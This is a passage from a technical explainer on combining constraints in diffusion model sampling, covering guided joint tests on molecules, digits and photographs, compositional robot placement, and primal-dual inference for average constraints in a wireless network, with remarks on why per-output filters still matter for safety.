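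Jaiswal and Farooque tried three pairs of tests. For molecules, they combined a ring requirement with a simplified version of the Lipinski filter, a screen for drug-like properties. For handwritten digits, they required an even number greater than 5. For photographs, they required many red pixels but low overall color saturation. In the training set, 1.28 percent of images meet both photograph requirements, compared with the 6.69 percent expected if the two were independent.

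| Pair of tests | Pass both, unguided | Pass both, guided | Product of the two guided pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 39.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| Digits | 16.1% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Photographs | 0.5% | 83.4% | 81.9% |

The photographs are the most surprising case, because the two requirements conflict and the theory gives no guarantee. Guiding toward both tests can still produce images that pass both, but the result does not establish that these images occur in the same proportions as under the filtered model. The FID, computed against only 140 real images that pass both tests, was worse at γ = 10 (131) than at γ = 5 (119), although the joint pass rate was higher at γ = 10.

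Reweighting the two gradients can help. Doubling the weight on the even-digit test raised the joint pass rate for digits to 74.3 percent. A safety system should still run the actual filters on the finished outputs, because none of these guided samplers passed every time. Guidance would then reduce the number of rejected outputs.

An earlier robotics method also adds separately learned factors. In *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models for constraints such as avoiding collisions and keeping objects stable, then combined them to choose where a robot should place each object. Robot planners often satisfy such constraints one at a time and backtrack when an early choice makes a later constraint impossible to satisfy, but the combined sampler considers them all together. Each factor is roughly uniform over the arrangements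 that meet its constraint, so there is no base model whose preferences the pool must preserve.

### Adjusting the weights during sampling

Pass-probability functions handle tests that every sample should pass. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, handle constraints on averages and find the multipliers while the sampler runs. After each denoising step, the method estimates what the finished samples will look like and averages the constraint violations over a batch that shares one set of multipliers. It then raises the multiplier of each violated constraint and lowers the others, but never below zero. One network supplies the scores for all values of the multipliers, so changing a threshold doesn't require retraining.

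They tested the method on a simulated wireless network in which 200 users interfere with one another. No single allocation of transmission power can give every user the required minimum rate of 0.6, but alternating between allocations can do so on average.

| Method | Average rate | Users who get the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 2.96 | 85.6% |
| Primal-dual inference | 2.80 | 95.5% |
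| Primal-dual Langevin sampling | 2.64 | 96.2% |
| Projection of each sample | 2.59 | 91.9% |
| Imitation of expert solutions | 2.48 | 99.3% |

Primal-dual inference reduced the average rate the least among these constrained methods, while imitation served the most users. Hadou and colleagues attribute the lower rates of the Langevin and projection methods to enforcing the constraints on every sample. This explains projection well, but elsewhere they describe Langevin sampling as a method for average constraints.

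When Hadou and colleagues fixed the multipliers at their final or average values and sampled again, total violations increased, so the full method's output does not match the pool at either setting. They suggest it behaves more like a mixture of pools with different multipliers. Their theory allows for this discrepancy because it guarantees closeness to the correct pool only up to errors in the scores, the sampler and the estimates of finished samples.

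The method also starts from a uniform distribution over possible solutions, whereas a filter or a KL penalty starts from a trained base model. A uniform start suits dividing radio power, where no earlier behavior needs preserving. Starting from a base model would require adding its log density to the objective, and diffusion models do not provide that density directly.

For safety, the more important difference is that an average constraint allows some bad outputs if others offset them. This is acceptable in the wireless network, where a bad allocation at one moment does no lasting damage if a better one follows. But a harmless reply to one user does not compensate another for a dangerous reply, so severe harms call for a test on every output. Average constraints are better suited to properties of the outputs as a whole, such as the share of biographies that are about women.
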